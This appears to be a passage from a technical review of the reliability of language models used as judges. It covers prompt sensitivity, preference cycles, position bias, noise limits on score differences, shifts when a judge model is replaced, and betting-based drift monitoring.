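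P(score ≥ k) = 1 / (1 + exp[−α_p(θ_j − β_pk)]).

θ_j is the estimated quality of the answer, which is the same for all four versions. α_p describes how sharply scores respond to quality under version p, and β_pk is the quality at which a score of at least k becomes as likely as not.

The fitted model provides two measures. Marginal reliability, ρ, is the share of variance in the quality estimates that reflects differences between answers rather than uncertainty in the estimates. Choi and colleagues require at least 0.7. C_V measures how much the spread of quality among answers with the same score changes across the four prompt versions. It is the standard deviation of that spread across the versions, divided by its mean, and should be at most 0.10.

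In the published results for text, 15 of 98 combinations of judge and criterion met both limits, and none of the combinations for judging images did. Results also varied by criterion for the same judge. For example, GPT-4o-mini had a C_V of 0.04 for the relevance of summaries and 0.92 for their factual consistency.

C_V doesn't isolate the effect of the wording, because the four versions don't include a repeat of the original prompt. Some of the measured variation may be the ordinary noise that Ayyagari found at temperature 0. C_V can also miss a uniform shift in scores. If a synonym raised every score by one point and none reached the top of the scale, the same answers would still share a score, so C_V would be zero. The change would appear in the β values instead.

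A follow-up test by Choi and colleagues suggests that the rating scale can cause a low ρ, although they interpret a low ρ as a fundamental limitation of the judge model. When GPT-4o rated the naturalness of dialogue, ρ was 0.57 on a three-point scale and 0.95 on a five-point scale. A high ρ isn't evidence of accuracy, because the statistical model infers "quality" from the judge's own scores, and a judge that consistently rewarded length could get a high value.

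More detailed instructions often made scores less sensitive to wording, and asking the judge to reason first sometimes reduced this sensitivity further. With both changes, GPT-4o's C_V for naturalness fell from 0.28 to 0.01, but GPT-4o-mini's rose from 0.11 to 0.47. A team should therefore test these changes on its own judge.

### Preferences that form a cycle

A judge's pairwise verdicts can be inconsistent with each other even when each verdict is the same on every run. A judge may prefer summary A to B, B to C, and C to A, and no ranking can agree with all three verdicts. This can happen when the summaries are nearly equal, or when the judge weighs different features in different pairs.

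*Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (Gupta and Kumar, 2026) looked for such cycles in the verdicts of four judges on 30 documents, each summarised by eight systems. Eight summaries form 56 groups of three, and the violation rate is the share of those groups that form a cycle. On coherence, the average violation rate was 0.8% to 4.1%, depending on the judge, but 33% to 50% of documents had at least one cycle. On fluency, as many as 67% of documents had at least one cycle, depending on the judge. In the worst case, Mistral Small's coherence verdicts on one document's summaries formed cycles in 17 of the 56 groups (30.4%), more than the 25% expected from random choices.

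The average rate of cycles is low but the share of documents with at least one is high, partly because each document offers 56 chances for a cycle. If cycles occurred independently at Llama 3.1 70B's average rate of 0.8%, about 36% of documents would have at least one. The observed share was 33%. Mistral Small's cycles were more clearly concentrated in particular documents. At its average rate of 4.1%, independent cycles would affect about 90% of documents, but they affected only 50%. Some concentration is expected because one unusual verdict can create several cycles in the same document.

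Gupta and Kumar recommend reporting the share of documents with a cycle and the full distribution of rates, which would help a team find documents that need human review. They also tried to repair the rankings by reversing the fewest verdicts needed to remove all cycles, but this didn't consistently improve agreement with people. With only eight systems to rank, the methods differed by only a single pair, so the test could hardly have detected a modest benefit.

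A judge whose verdicts contain no cycles can still judge badly. If the systems always appeared in the same order, a judge that always chose the first slot would produce a perfectly consistent ranking. Mistral Small's verdicts formed few cycles on average, yet its overall ranking of the systems on coherence barely correlated with the human ranking (Kendall's tau of 0.07).

### Stable verdicts that are wrong

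Norman and colleagues also found that a highly repeatable judge can be biased. They ran 16 of their judges three to five times, with caching disabled, and reported each judge's agreement with itself as test–retest reliability. Qwen 3 8B had the highest reliability, 0.992, but also the strongest position bias in the study. On JudgeBench, its agreement with the correct labels was the third lowest of 21 judges. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a reliability of 0.988 and the second-strongest position bias.

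High test–retest reliability is compatible with position bias, because a judge that favours the first slot in every run repeats the same error. Norman and colleagues, who call the combination a paradox, advise checking that position bias is below 0.10 whenever reliability exceeds 0.95. The check is worth doing at any level of reliability, since a noisy judge can be biased too.

Repeatability also depends on item difficulty. Average test–retest reliability fell from 0.943 on MT-Bench to 0.911 on the harder JudgeBench, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's fell from 0.988 to 0.915. A team that measures noise on easy items will underestimate it on hard ones.

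### How large a difference has to be

The flip rate gives a quick estimate of how far a win rate can move when nothing has changed. If a judge picks an answer with probability p, two runs disagree with probability f = 2p(1 − p), and the variance of one verdict is p(1 − p), or f/2. Averaging over n prompts divides this variance by n. The difference between two win rates then has a variance of f/n, so 95% of differences due to noise alone will be smaller than about

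2 · √(f/n).

For Gemini 2.5 Pro on Arena-Hard, f is 0.049 and n is 500, so the limit is about 2 percentage points. For Haiku, it is about 0.3 points. Averaging k runs for each win rate divides f by k. Ties make the true limit slightly smaller.

The two Llama models provide a rough check. Given Gemini 2.5 Pro's flip rate on AlpacaEval, the difference between two models' scores has a standard deviation of about 0.8 points. If the true gap is 0.3 points, the models' order should reverse in a little over a third of runs, and it reversed in four out of ten.

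For numeric marks, the corresponding limit is 2.8 · σ_r / √n, where σ_r is the run-to-run standard deviation and n is the number of essays. Sunkavalli's run-to-run variance of 1,877 gives a σ_r of about 43 points. Noise alone could therefore make two marks for the same essay differ by 120 points out of 1,000, but two averages over the same 100 essays should differ by no more than about 12.

These limits apply only to the prompts in the test. To claim that one system is better in general, a team must also allow for the chance that different prompts would have favoured the other. Ayyagari estimated the effects of run-to-run noise and prompt choice for the nine pairs of adjacent systems on Gemini 2.5 Pro's Arena-Hard leaderboard. Run-to-run noise alone left three pairs too close to separate, and prompt choice alone left six. The two combined also left six, so a perfectly repeatable judge would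 not have separated any more pairs. Adding prompts is usually a better use of calls than repeating runs, because it reduces both kinds of error.

A team can test a gap between two systems' scores with a paired bootstrap. The team draws a new set of prompts at random from the old ones, allowing repeats, recalculates both scores on that set, and repeats the process thousands of times. Ayyagari recommends treating the systems as tied unless the original leader stays ahead in at least 97.5% of the draws. For the candidates in this study, Arena-Hard gaps below 3 percentage points and MT-Bench gaps below 0.2 points were too small to support a ranking. Other benchmarks and candidates will have different limits.

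To check for drift, a team re-scores the same stored answers, so the choice of prompts adds no noise and the smaller re-run limit applies. A shift beyond that limit is evidence that the judge now scores these answers differently, while a smaller shift may be noise or drift too small for the test to detect. The formula assumes that errors on different items are independent, which may not hold if a change in hardware or server load affects a whole run. Complete runs on several different days therefore give a safer estimate of the noise than ten runs in one afternoon.

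## What changes when the judge model is replaced

When the same judge is run repeatedly, its scores vary around a stable average. A new model version can shift that average, change the order of the items or make their scores too similar to distinguish. Teams usually keep the same prompt and pass mark when they switch models, so old and new scores look comparable even if they are not. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) proposes a simple model of these changes and tests it on several judge replacements.

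### Origin, order and resolution

The score that version v of a judge gives to item x is

s_v(x) = g_v(w_v · z(x) + b_v).

Here z(x) lists the judge's assessments of the item on separate criteria, such as soundness and novelty. The weights w_v set how much each criterion counts, b_v is an offset, and g_v is an increasing function that turns the total into a score. Changing the offset moves the origin of the scale, while changing the relative weights can alter the order of items. If g_v becomes flat, different totals receive the same score and the judge loses resolution.

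In an invented example, the old judge adds soundness and novelty. The last three columns show possible replacements: one adds an extra point, one counts soundness twice and ignores novelty, and one gives everything a 7.

| Proposal | Soundness | Novelty | Old score | Origin moved | Order changed | Resolution lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 7 |
| B | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
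| C | 2 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 4 | 7 |
| D | 5 | 1 | 6 | 7 | 10 | 7 |
| E | 4 | 4 | 8 | 9 | 8 | 7 |
| Average | | | 5.2 | 6.2 | 6.0 | 7.0 |

All three replacements give a higher average score than the original judge, so a team that compared only averages would call each of them more lenient. Recalibration fully corrects for only the first replacement, by adding one point to every old score.

In the second case, the new judge reverses the order of two pairs, putting B above C and D above E. No increasing map from old scores to new ones can do that. A map that goes up and down could fit these five proposals, but it would fail on a sixth with a soundness of 2 and a novelty of 2. The old judge gives both this proposal and B a 4, while the new judge gives this proposal a 4 and B a 6, so no function of the old score can produce both new scores. Zhang and Yang prove more generally that, if the items are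 varied enough, an increasing map from old to new scores exists only when the new weights are a positive multiple of the old ones.

If a map from the old judge's scores to the new judge's would turn every old score into a 7, it would lose the information in the old scores. The team then has to keep the old judge or find a prompt that works with the new one.

### Three replacements under fixed conditions

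Zhang and Yang tested three cases in which a newer version of an open-weight model replaced an older one as judge: Qwen 3.5 to 3.6, Gemma 3 to 4, and Mistral-Small 3.1 to 3.2. The Qwen and Mistral models stayed the same size, while Gemma grew from 27 to 31 billion parameters. They ran fixed copies of the weights, so no provider could alter a judge during the study.

The judges scored 348 research proposals based on machine-learning conference submissions from 2022 to 2026. Human reviewers had already rated the submissions' soundness and identified defects. The anchor set held 48 proposals (12 clean, 12 flawed and 24 ordinary), and the other 300 formed the pool. The researchers worked in six stages, fixed the prompts and analysis for each stage before collecting its judge outputs, and logged 17 amendments.

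The table gives shifts in units of the scores' standard deviation (SD). Separation is the gap between the average scores of clean and flawed anchors, also in SD. Turnover is the share of the old judge's top 30% that falls outside the new judge's top 30%.

| Replacement | Shift on anchors | Shift on pool | Separation | Turnover in top 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 → 3.6 | 0.31 more lenient | 0.33 more lenient | 1.88 → 3.17 | 37% |
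| Gemma 3 → 4 | 0.30 stricter | 0.11 stricter | 1.00 → 3.92 | 39% |
| Mistral-Small 3.1 → 3.2 | 0.65 more lenient | 0.45 more lenient | 0.73 → 0.24 | 59% |

Qwen's shift was almost the same on the anchors and the pool, and the new version was better at separating clean proposals from flawed ones. The direction of Gemma's shift is uncertain because its interval on the pool includes zero and its result on the anchors isn't significant after correction for the number of tests.

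Mistral-Small 3.2 gave 93% of the pool the same score, so its scores hardly distinguish one proposal from another. This is a bigger problem than the leniency suggested by its higher average. Its replies showed no obvious fault. The parser read all of them, and the written reasons were specific to each proposal, with an average overlap in phrasing of under 5%.

A judge's reasons can be specific and still wrong, but the newer model could find some faults. When Zhang and Yang asked it to list defects without giving a score, it listed an average of 8.75 for flawed anchors and 8.0 for clean ones. Its predecessor listed slightly fewer for flawed anchors than for clean ones. The failure therefore seems to occur when the newer model converts its assessment into a score.

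The collapse also depended on the prompt. Rewording the rubric without changing its meaning cut the share of anchors given the most common score from 90% to 65%, whereas changing the temperature made little difference. In a separate test on 48 pieces of code, Mistral-Small 3.2 used its scale normally. The collapse is therefore specific to one judge configuration on one kind of material, and a team that checked the model only on code would have missed it.

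The 59% turnover is hard to interpret because 93% of proposals share a score, so the rule for breaking ties decides most of the top 30%. Choosing at random would give a turnover of about 70%. The paper's later comparison with repeated runs implies different turnovers, about 34% for Mistral and 52% for Gemma, perhaps because it treated ties or the pool differently. The scores clearly collapsed, but the turnover figures aren't enough to determine which replacement changed the selection most.

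### Whether different knowledge explains the gap

A newer model's training data may cover a proposal's subject better, or may include the published paper. If that explains the change in scores, giving the older and newer models the same information should bring their scores closer together. Zhang and Yang tested this with an "information ladder", giving the judges first the rubric alone, then the rubric with a set of facts about the proposal, and then the rubric with a short statement of the proposal's defects.

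Each addition had a placebo. Real facts might name the datasets planned for the study, while placebo facts described the research area in general. The placebo for a defect statement was a statement written for another proposal. A model from a fourth family wrote the material, so neither version of a judge received text from its own family.

| What both versions received | Qwen: new version more lenient by | Gemma: new version stricter by |
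|---|---|---|
| Rubric only | 0.32 SD | 0.26 SD |
| Rubric and real facts | 0.24 SD | 0.23 SD |
| Rubric and placebo facts | 0.15 SD | 0.15 SD |

Identical facts closed only 0.06 SD of the gap on average, with an interval from −0.04 to 0.16. The placebo facts closed more of it than the real ones. Without the placebo, the small improvement for Qwen might have looked like evidence that knowledge mattered. Adding any text probably changes how the two versions score.

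The result does not show that knowledge is irrelevant. The researchers deliberately left evaluations out of the facts, which covered only about 5% of the defects that human reviewers had found. Two judges could both have all of these facts and still have different information about a method's weaknesses.

The defect statements covered 29% of the reviewers' points, but their effect is unclear. For flawed proposals, they narrowed the gap between the Qwen and Gemma versions by an estimated 0.18 SD (interval −0.01 to 0.37). An exploratory comparison with the mismatched statements looked significant, but a pre-registered repeat with the Mistral judges showed no effect. The repeat used only 33 proposals, and its interval was wide enough to include a moderate benefit.

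Prior exposure to the papers may explain a small part of the gap. Qwen 3.6 could name the titles of 29% of the proposals tested for recognition, compared with 12% for Qwen 3.5. The gap between versions was 0.155 SD larger for recognised proposals. Supplying real facts reduced this excess to 0.04 SD, while placebo facts left it unchanged, as we would expect if prior knowledge were responsible. But a direct comparison of recognised and unrecognised proposals was too imprecise to confirm the effect, and the recognised ones were also older and better rated.

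Placebo defect statements, which belonged to other proposals, lowered Qwen 3.5's scores for clean proposals by 0.95 points but Qwen 3.6's by only 0.30. An upgrade can therefore change a judge's cross-sensitivity to authoritative text as well as its severity.

### Why one map leaves most differences in place

Identical facts don't restore the old scores, so a team might try to convert old scores to new ones with a single formula. Zhang and Yang did this for Qwen and Gemma with a straight line fitted to the pool. It reduced the spread of the item-level differences by less than 8%, from 1.14 to 1.06 points for Qwen and from 1.33 to 1.29 for Gemma.

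A map can still correct the average gap. For Qwen, lines fitted to 80 random proposals from the pool typically removed about 80% of it on the remaining proposals. A line fitted to 24 anchors made the gap slightly larger, so the choice of anchors mattered more than the form of the map.

The figure of under 8% is stronger evidence for Gemma than for Qwen, because some of the spread is run-to-run noise that no map should be expected to predict. When both versions scored the pool again, the item-level gaps correlated with those from the first pass at 0.81 for Gemma and 0.25 for Qwen. Most of what the line failed to remove for Qwen was therefore run-to-run noise rather than lasting disagreement about particular proposals, and averaging several runs would shrink it.

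The shift from Gemma 3 to Gemma 4 also changed direction with proposal quality. Gemma 4 was 0.80 SD stricter than Gemma 3 on the weakest third of proposals, as ranked by human reviewers' overall scores, but 0.43 SD more lenient on the strongest third. Adding a constant to every score can't reproduce this pattern. The researchers treat it as a sign that the order of the proposals changed, but it can also occur when the order stays the same. For example, if the old judge gives three proposals 6, 7 and 8 and the new one gives them 3, 6 and 9, a linear rescaling converts the old scores exactly into the new ones. Gemma 3 compressed its anchor scores into the range from 6 to 8, so it's likely that Gemma 4 stretched the scale to some extent.

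The failure of the fitted line and the weak agreement between the two versions' rankings are better evidence that the order changed. The new order may also be better, since Gemma 4's scores had a rank correlation of 0.59 with the reviewers' soundness ratings, compared with 0.29 to 0.35 for the other five judges. A team that kept Gemma 3 for continuity would be keeping a judge that agreed less with the reviewers.

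### The 200-call compatibility test

Zhang and Yang propose a test to run before a new judge scores anything important. The old and new judges each score a set of anchors from the same domain more than once, including items known to be clean and items known to be flawed. With 48 anchors and two passes per judge, this takes 192 calls. The team running the test then asks three questions in order and stops at the first problem.

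| Question | Trigger | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Has the judge lost resolution? | More than half of the scores share one value, or separation is below 0.30 | Don't deploy the new judge |
| Has the order changed? | Rank agreement between versions is below each version's agreement with itself | Re-score the old items, or keep the old judge |
| Has the origin moved? | The versions fall on opposite sides of the pass mark for more than 10% of anchors | Calibrate on the anchors |

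The first question needs both of its triggers because separation alone flagged Mistral-Small 3.2 in only 51% of resamplings of the anchors. Its separation of 0.24 was very close to the limit, but its concentration of scores on one value was far beyond the limit for that measure. For judges that work normally, about 24 anchors gave the same diagnosis as all 48 in nearly every sample, if they included both clean and flawed items.

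The researchers settled the thresholds after seeing some of the results from the three replacements, so the test's success on those replacements is weak evidence that it works. They then froze two of the thresholds, for separation and for disagreement at the pass mark, and tried them on two pairs of judges accessed through APIs.

GPT-5.5 scored the anchors 0.45 SD lower than GPT-5.4 did (interval 0.32 to 0.57). Separation stayed high, at 3.11 for GPT-5.5 and 3.52 for GPT-5.4, but the versions disagreed about the pass mark on 12.5% of anchors, so the rule called for calibration. When both versions scored 220 proposals from the pool, the shift grew to 0.73 SD and disagreement at the pass mark to 33%. A map fitted on the anchors cut that disagreement to 19%. Calibration was therefore useful, but the change was much larger on the pool than on the anchors. The anchor result was also close to the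 threshold for calibration, since the versions disagreed on six of 48 anchors and five are enough to exceed a 10% limit.

The other pair of judges came from DeepSeek. V4 pro scored the anchors 0.42 SD higher than V4 flash did, with slightly better separation. The rule again recommended calibration, but nobody scored the pool to check whether it would help. Flash and pro are different tiers of the same generation, so this is a change to a stronger judge rather than a newer one.

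### A difficulty with the order question

Rank agreement between Qwen 3.5 and 3.6 was lower than either version's agreement with itself, so a team applying the second question literally would stop there and re-score. The researchers, however, describe Qwen's change as mainly one of origin, which calls for calibration instead.

The table shows rank agreement as Kendall's tau. The first three rows come from the pool, and the GPT row comes from the anchors.

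| Replacement | Old with new | Old with itself | New with itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 → 3.6 | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Gemma 3 → 4 | 0.51 | 0.70 | 0.82 |
| Mistral-Small 3.1 → 3.2 | 0.19 | 0.34 | 0.76 |
| GPT-5.4 → GPT-5.5 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.92 |

Every row meets the trigger condition. Mistral would have failed the first question, but Qwen and GPT would both be assigned "re-score" instead of "calibrate". The blind trials on API judges didn't expose this conflict because the frozen rule left out the order question. Those trials support a shorter, two-question test, not the full sequence.

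Part of the shortfall in Qwen's agreement is probably real. If two noisy judges share the same underlying order, their agreement should be close to the geometric mean of their repeat-run figures. This formula is exact only for ordinary correlations, but it gives a rough guide of 0.69 for Qwen and 0.76 for Gemma. The observed values are lower by 0.08 and 0.25. Qwen's order seems to have changed a little and Gemma's a lot, but the trigger treats both changes alike because it sets no minimum size. With enough data, almost any replacement would probably trigger re-scoring.

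A limit on the number of changed decisions would be more useful. Replacing Qwen changed 12% of the top 30%, and replacing Gemma changed 35%, both on top of the turnover from repeated runs of the same versions. With 220 proposals, the top 30% is 66 proposals, so that is about 8 and 23 extra changes. A team could decide in advance which of these numbers it would accept.

The right action also depends on how the team uses the scores. Calibration can reduce disagreement at a fixed pass mark, as it did for GPT-5.5, but it doesn't change rankings. A team that selects the top 30% should therefore re-score everything if it can. If it can re-score only some items, calibration makes the remaining old scores more comparable with the new ones. In a simulation of that case with Qwen, calibration raised the match with the new judge's own selection from 0.78 to 0.83, where 1 is a perfect match.

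### Version changes in essay marking

The essay audit by Sunkavalli includes five changes of judge on the Portuguese essays, which are marked out of 1,000. All five changed severity by more than chance could explain. However, the judges ran on a hosted service, so a change in the serving system may account for part of a shift. The table also gives two measures of agreement with the human marks. Weighted kappa penalises large disagreements more than small ones and, unlike correlation, usually falls when a judge is systematically harsh.

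| Change of judge | Shift in average mark | Average minus human mark | Correlation | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 → 4.5 | +45 | −101 → −56 | 0.51 → 0.51 | 0.32 → 0.36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 → 4.6 | −133 | −56 → −189 | 0.51 → 0.53 | 0.36 → 0.25 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 → 4.6 | −19 | −127 → −147 | 0.55 → 0.56 | 0.35 → 0.35 |
| Nova Lite → Nova 2 Lite | +125 | −148 → −23 | 0.47 → 0.50 | 0.18 → 0.33 |
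| Llama 3.3 70B → Llama 4 Maverick | −71 | +30 → −40 | 0.50 → 0.53 | 0.38 → 0.38 |

Sunkavalli registered a "silent drift" hypothesis that an update would change the judge's severity while weighted kappa changed by no more than 0.02. The hypothesis failed for all five changes. For four of them, the interval for the change in kappa excluded zero, and for Llama the result was inconclusive.

None of the five correlations changed by more than 0.03, so a school that monitors only correlation can still miss drift. When Sonnet 4.6 replaced 4.5, such a school would have seen the correlation improve slightly while the average mark fell by 133 points.

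A school that compared last year's marks from Sonnet 4.5 with this year's from Sonnet 4.6 would see marks fall sharply even if the students wrote just as well. Calibrating each version separately on 100 human-marked essays removed the false decline on average and left an error of at most about 13 points in 95% of simulated cases. Re-scoring the same 20 essays with both versions would detect four of the five shifts at least 86% of the time, but detecting the 19-point shift would take about 100 essays.

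### Whether a newer judge is a better one

A change in severity doesn't show whether a judge has become more accurate. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab, 2026) tested successive versions of Gemini, GPT, Qwen and Llama models with fixed prompts. The judges graded each passage's relevance to a search query from 0 to 3, and the study counted exact matches with human grades. One prompt, UMBRELA, asked for the grade directly. The other, EXAM, asked the judge to rate how well the passage answered a set of questions, and the grade was derived from those ratings.

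Llama's newer versions did better with both the UMBRELA and EXAM prompts, but most model families had no steady trend. On the 2019 test set, replacing GPT-4o Mini with GPT-5 Mini cut exact matches from 55.8% to 35.6% with UMBRELA but raised them from 39.0% to 45.1% with EXAM. Qwen's exact matches with EXAM fell from 47.9% to 15.2% between two versions, then rose to 56.4% with the next. Run-to-run noise can't explain swings of this size, since the standard deviation of exact matches was below 0.1 percentage points in three repeated runs of the Gemini Flash models.

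A replacement judge that is more accurate overall can also make new mistakes. Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite matched the human grades more often than version 3.1 under UMBRELA, but it got wrong 5.7% of the cases that the older version had right. Yu and colleagues attribute such errors to several causes, including giving too much weight to one aspect of relevance, matching keywords superficially and applying the criteria too strictly.

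*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) tested four sizes of Qwen3 and four successive releases of MiniMax M2 as judges of pairwise choices from three datasets. Of 18 comparisons between adjacent sizes or releases, only two showed a significant gain after correction, both between the Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. On LLMBar, a benchmark with deliberately misleading answers, accuracy rose from 46% to 62% between those two models.

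None of the MiniMax updates changed accuracy by more than 2.2 percentage points, and none of those changes was significant. Releases with the same accuracy can still give different verdicts. If a new version corrects 30 old mistakes and makes 30 new ones, its accuracy stays the same while 60 verdicts change. The study also doesn't measure severity, because a judge that must pick one of two answers gives no scores that could shift up or down.

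Teams that train their own judge may keep using it while the systems it evaluates change. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, trained judges on answers from weaker, mostly older models and tested them on answers from stronger, mostly newer ones. On mathematics problems, accuracy fell for every judge and training method. Retraining on answers from the stronger models raised accuracy on the same test by up to 7.6 percentage points, so outdated training data caused at least part of the fall. Mistakes by strong models may also be harder to spot.

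The retrained judges were about as accurate as before on the weaker models' answers, with small losses under some training methods and gains under others. Singh and colleagues conclude that a retrained judge can replace the old one with little loss of performance, which holds for accuracy in pairwise choices. A team that uses numeric scores would still need to check whether the new judge's scores are higher or lower overall than the old one's.

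### Are newer judges stricter?

Qwen 3.6, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Nova 2 Lite were all clearly more lenient judges than the versions they replaced. Zhang and Yang describe the belief that a newer judge will be harsher as a common planning assumption, but these three cases show that it does not always hold. Whether newer judges are usually stricter is harder to test because nobody has drawn a representative sample of replacements.

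Two other studies happen to compare older and newer models as judges. In *A systematic comparison of Large Language Models for automated assignment assessment* (2025), models graded programming assignments as 0, 0.5 or 1. The average grade fell from 0.511 with GPT-4o to 0.479 with GPT-4.1 and 0.414 with GPT-5. It also fell across the three "mini" versions, from 0.515 to 0.434 and then 0.398, but rose from 0.290 with GPT-4.1 nano to 0.377 with GPT-5 nano. *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* (2026) compared scores for research papers in finance and accounting. GPT-5 gave every paper a lower score for correctness than GPT-4o did, by 1.74 points on average for the finance papers, but the overall score for those papers did not change.

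| Material | Newer version stricter | Newer version more lenient | No clear change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research proposals | GPT-5.4 → 5.5 | Qwen 3.5 → 3.6, Mistral-Small 3.1 → 3.2 | Gemma 3 → 4 |
| Code review | | Mistral-Small 3.1 → 3.2 | Qwen 3.5 → 3.6, Gemma 3 → 4 |
| Essays | Sonnet 4.5 → 4.6, Opus 4.5 → 4.6, Llama 3.3 → 4 | Sonnet 4 → 4.5, Nova Lite → 2 Lite | |
| Programming assignments | GPT-4o → 4.1 → 5, and the mini versions | GPT-4.1 nano → GPT-5 nano | |
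| Finance papers | GPT-4o → GPT-5 (correctness) | | GPT-4o → GPT-5 (overall score) |

Much of the evidence for the claim comes from OpenAI's models. Each newer OpenAI version in the table was stricter, except for the nano models and the overall score for finance papers. People who have mostly used OpenAI's models as judges may therefore have good reason to believe the claim, but it doesn't generalize to other providers. Even for OpenAI, the evidence covers only three kinds of material, and Qwen's results show that scores can shift on one kind but not on another.

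A stricter judge isn't necessarily closer to the human standard. Sonnet 4.6 moved further below the human essay marks when it became stricter, while Nova 2 Lite moved much closer to them by becoming more lenient. In the research-proposal experiment, Qwen 3.5 had scored clean proposals too low, so a more lenient successor was an improvement.

A judge's scores can also be more lenient than another's even when its comments are more critical. Zhang and Yang had another model count the defects mentioned in each judge's written reasons. Qwen 3.6 mentioned 0.77 more defects per proposal than Qwen 3.5, although it gave higher scores. Nobody checked those counts against human coding, but they suggest that a team can't infer the direction of a score shift from how critical the new judge's comments are.

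## Detecting drift and separating judge drift from system drift

A team that plans to replace its judge can compare the old and new versions first. But if a provider changes a hosted judge without notice, the team may see only that the average score has fallen. The product may have got worse, or the judge may have become stricter. If the team guesses wrong, it will either withdraw a good update or leave a real fault in place.

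A team can't tell from the product's scores alone whether the system or the judge has drifted. An average score could fall from 0.70 to 0.62 because the answers got worse or because the judge became stricter. To distinguish the two, the team needs some answers whose quality can't have changed.

### Why fixed anchors isolate the judge

A team can also use its calibration anchors to detect drift, because changes to the product don't affect these old answers or their human labels. If the judge's scores on the anchors drop by more than its run-to-run noise, some part of the judge configuration has changed. Steady scores on the anchors don't rule out a change in how the judge scores other material.

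Li built a monitor on this principle, using the gap between the judge's score and the human label. Suppose people gave an answer 0.50, the old judge gave it 0.75 and the new judge gives it 0.65. The gap has fallen by 0.10, from 0.25 to 0.15, and it would have changed by the same amount whatever the human label was. The old judge's stored scores are therefore enough to detect a change, and comparing the old and new scores for each answer would probably be less noisy. Human labels are then needed to find out whether the judge has moved closer to people's opinions and to recalibrate it.

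### A running bet that the judge has changed

Li's method treats monitoring as a series of bets. The judge scores each answer on R rubrics, and all scores run from 0 to 1.

1. Before monitoring starts, the judge scores every anchor.
2. After every fifth product item, the current judge re-scores one anchor chosen at random.
3. The monitor calculates a rescaled gap, g = (judge score − human label + 1) / 2, so that 0.5 means exact agreement. The baseline q is the average of g over all anchors at the start.
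4. It turns the gap into a betting e-value. To test for a stricter judge, e = 1 + λ(q − g). To test for a more lenient one, e = 1 + λ(g − q). The size of the bet, λ, depends only on earlier checks.
5. It multiplies the e-values together. The running product, which starts at 1, is the accumulated wealth.
6. It raises an alarm when the wealth of any bet reaches 2R/α, where α is the accepted risk of a false alarm.

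With q = 0.60 and λ = 2, a gap g of 0.55 multiplies the "stricter" wealth by 1.10, and a gap of 0.65 multiplies it by 0.90. If the judge hasn't changed, g averages q, so the expected multiplier is 1 and the bet is fair. If the judge has become stricter, g tends to fall below q and the wealth tends to grow. Li sets λ to the average past deviation divided by the average squared deviation, so the bets grow as evidence accumulates in one direction. A cap on λ stops the wealth from going negative.

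The alarm threshold comes from Ville's inequality. A gambler who starts with one coin, plays only fair games and never goes into debt has at most a 1 in 100 chance of ever reaching 100 coins. The team places ten bets, one for each of the five rubrics in each of the two directions. With α = 0.1, the threshold is 10/0.1 = 100, so each bet has at most a 1% chance of a false alarm, and the chance of any false alarm among the ten is at most 10%. These limits hold however long the monitoring runs, so the team can look at the wealth after every check.

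Repeating an ordinary significance test to check for drift makes a false alarm more likely. When nothing has drifted, a single test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm, and 20 independent tests have a 64% chance of at least one.

A rough calculation shows how quickly the bets can detect a judge change. If the change moves the rescaled gap by δ, and single gaps have standard deviation σ, the logarithm of the wealth grows by about δ²/(2σ²) per check. For a shift of 0.03, which is 0.06 on the original scale, and an assumed standard deviation of 0.1, the growth per check is 0.0009/0.02 = 0.045. The natural logarithm of 100 is 4.6, so an alarm takes about 100 checks, or 500 product items at one anchor in five. A shift half as large takes four times as long. The actual wait will be somewhat longer, because the formula assumes the best possible bet from the start and a real process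 has to learn it.

### Two alarms and a guard window

A second betting process monitors the product and tests only for falls in quality. A cheap judge scores every item, and the strong judge, which is checked against the anchors, scores a random 30%. The strong judge's scores correct the cheap judge's errors. The process keeps separate wealth for each combination of rubric and topic, because in Li's tests a pooled version never detected a mild fault confined to one topic.

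If the strong judge becomes stricter, the product appears to get worse and this process may raise a false system alarm. The guard-window rule therefore compares the times of the two alarms:

- If neither process raises an alarm, the verdict is "none".
- If the anchor alarm comes before the system alarm, or no more than W items after it, the verdict is "judge". An anchor alarm alone gives the same verdict.
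- If the system alarm comes and no anchor alarm follows within W items, the verdict is "system".

The team therefore waits W items after a system alarm before attributing it to a change in the product. When both the judge and the product have changed, the intended verdict is "judge", because the team can't trust the system alarm until the judge has been recalibrated.

The 10% bound limits how often the rule attributes drift to an unchanged judge. Li's conclusion instead describes it as a limit on how often the rule attributes a judge change to the system, but the proofs give no fixed limit on that error. Its frequency depends on whether the anchor process detects the change before the other process does, which it may not.

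### Results on two datasets

Li tested the method on HelpSteer2, a set of assistant answers with human ratings on five rubrics, and on TL;DR, a set of summaries of Reddit posts with ratings on four. Each condition had 60 simulated streams of 1,200 items, with any change after item 300. The main set-up used 200 anchors and re-scored one after every five items.

The strong judge was Gemini 3.1 Pro. In one test, Gemini 3.5 Flash replaced it and gave slightly higher scores on nearly every rubric. Another test kept Gemini 3.1 Pro but used a stricter prompt, with instructions to choose the lower mark when in doubt. The table compares three detectors on the same anchor scores. Page–Hinkley is a classical method that adds up deviations from the average. Each cell gives the result for HelpSteer2, then TL;DR.

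| Detector | False alarms without drift | Milder judge detected | Stricter prompt detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Betting process | 3% / 3% | 97% / 83% | 97% / 100% |
| Repeated z-test | 75% / 67% | 73% / 83% | 73% / 83% |
| Page–Hinkley | 8% / 3% | 8% / 40% | 65% / 100% |

After every check, the z-test compares a moving window of recent gaps with the baseline at the 5% level. Li calls it the industry default without citing evidence, but any team that re-tests a dashboard this way will have the same problem with false alarms. Page–Hinkley kept false alarms low, but it needed 60 drift-free streams to set its threshold and usually missed the milder judge.

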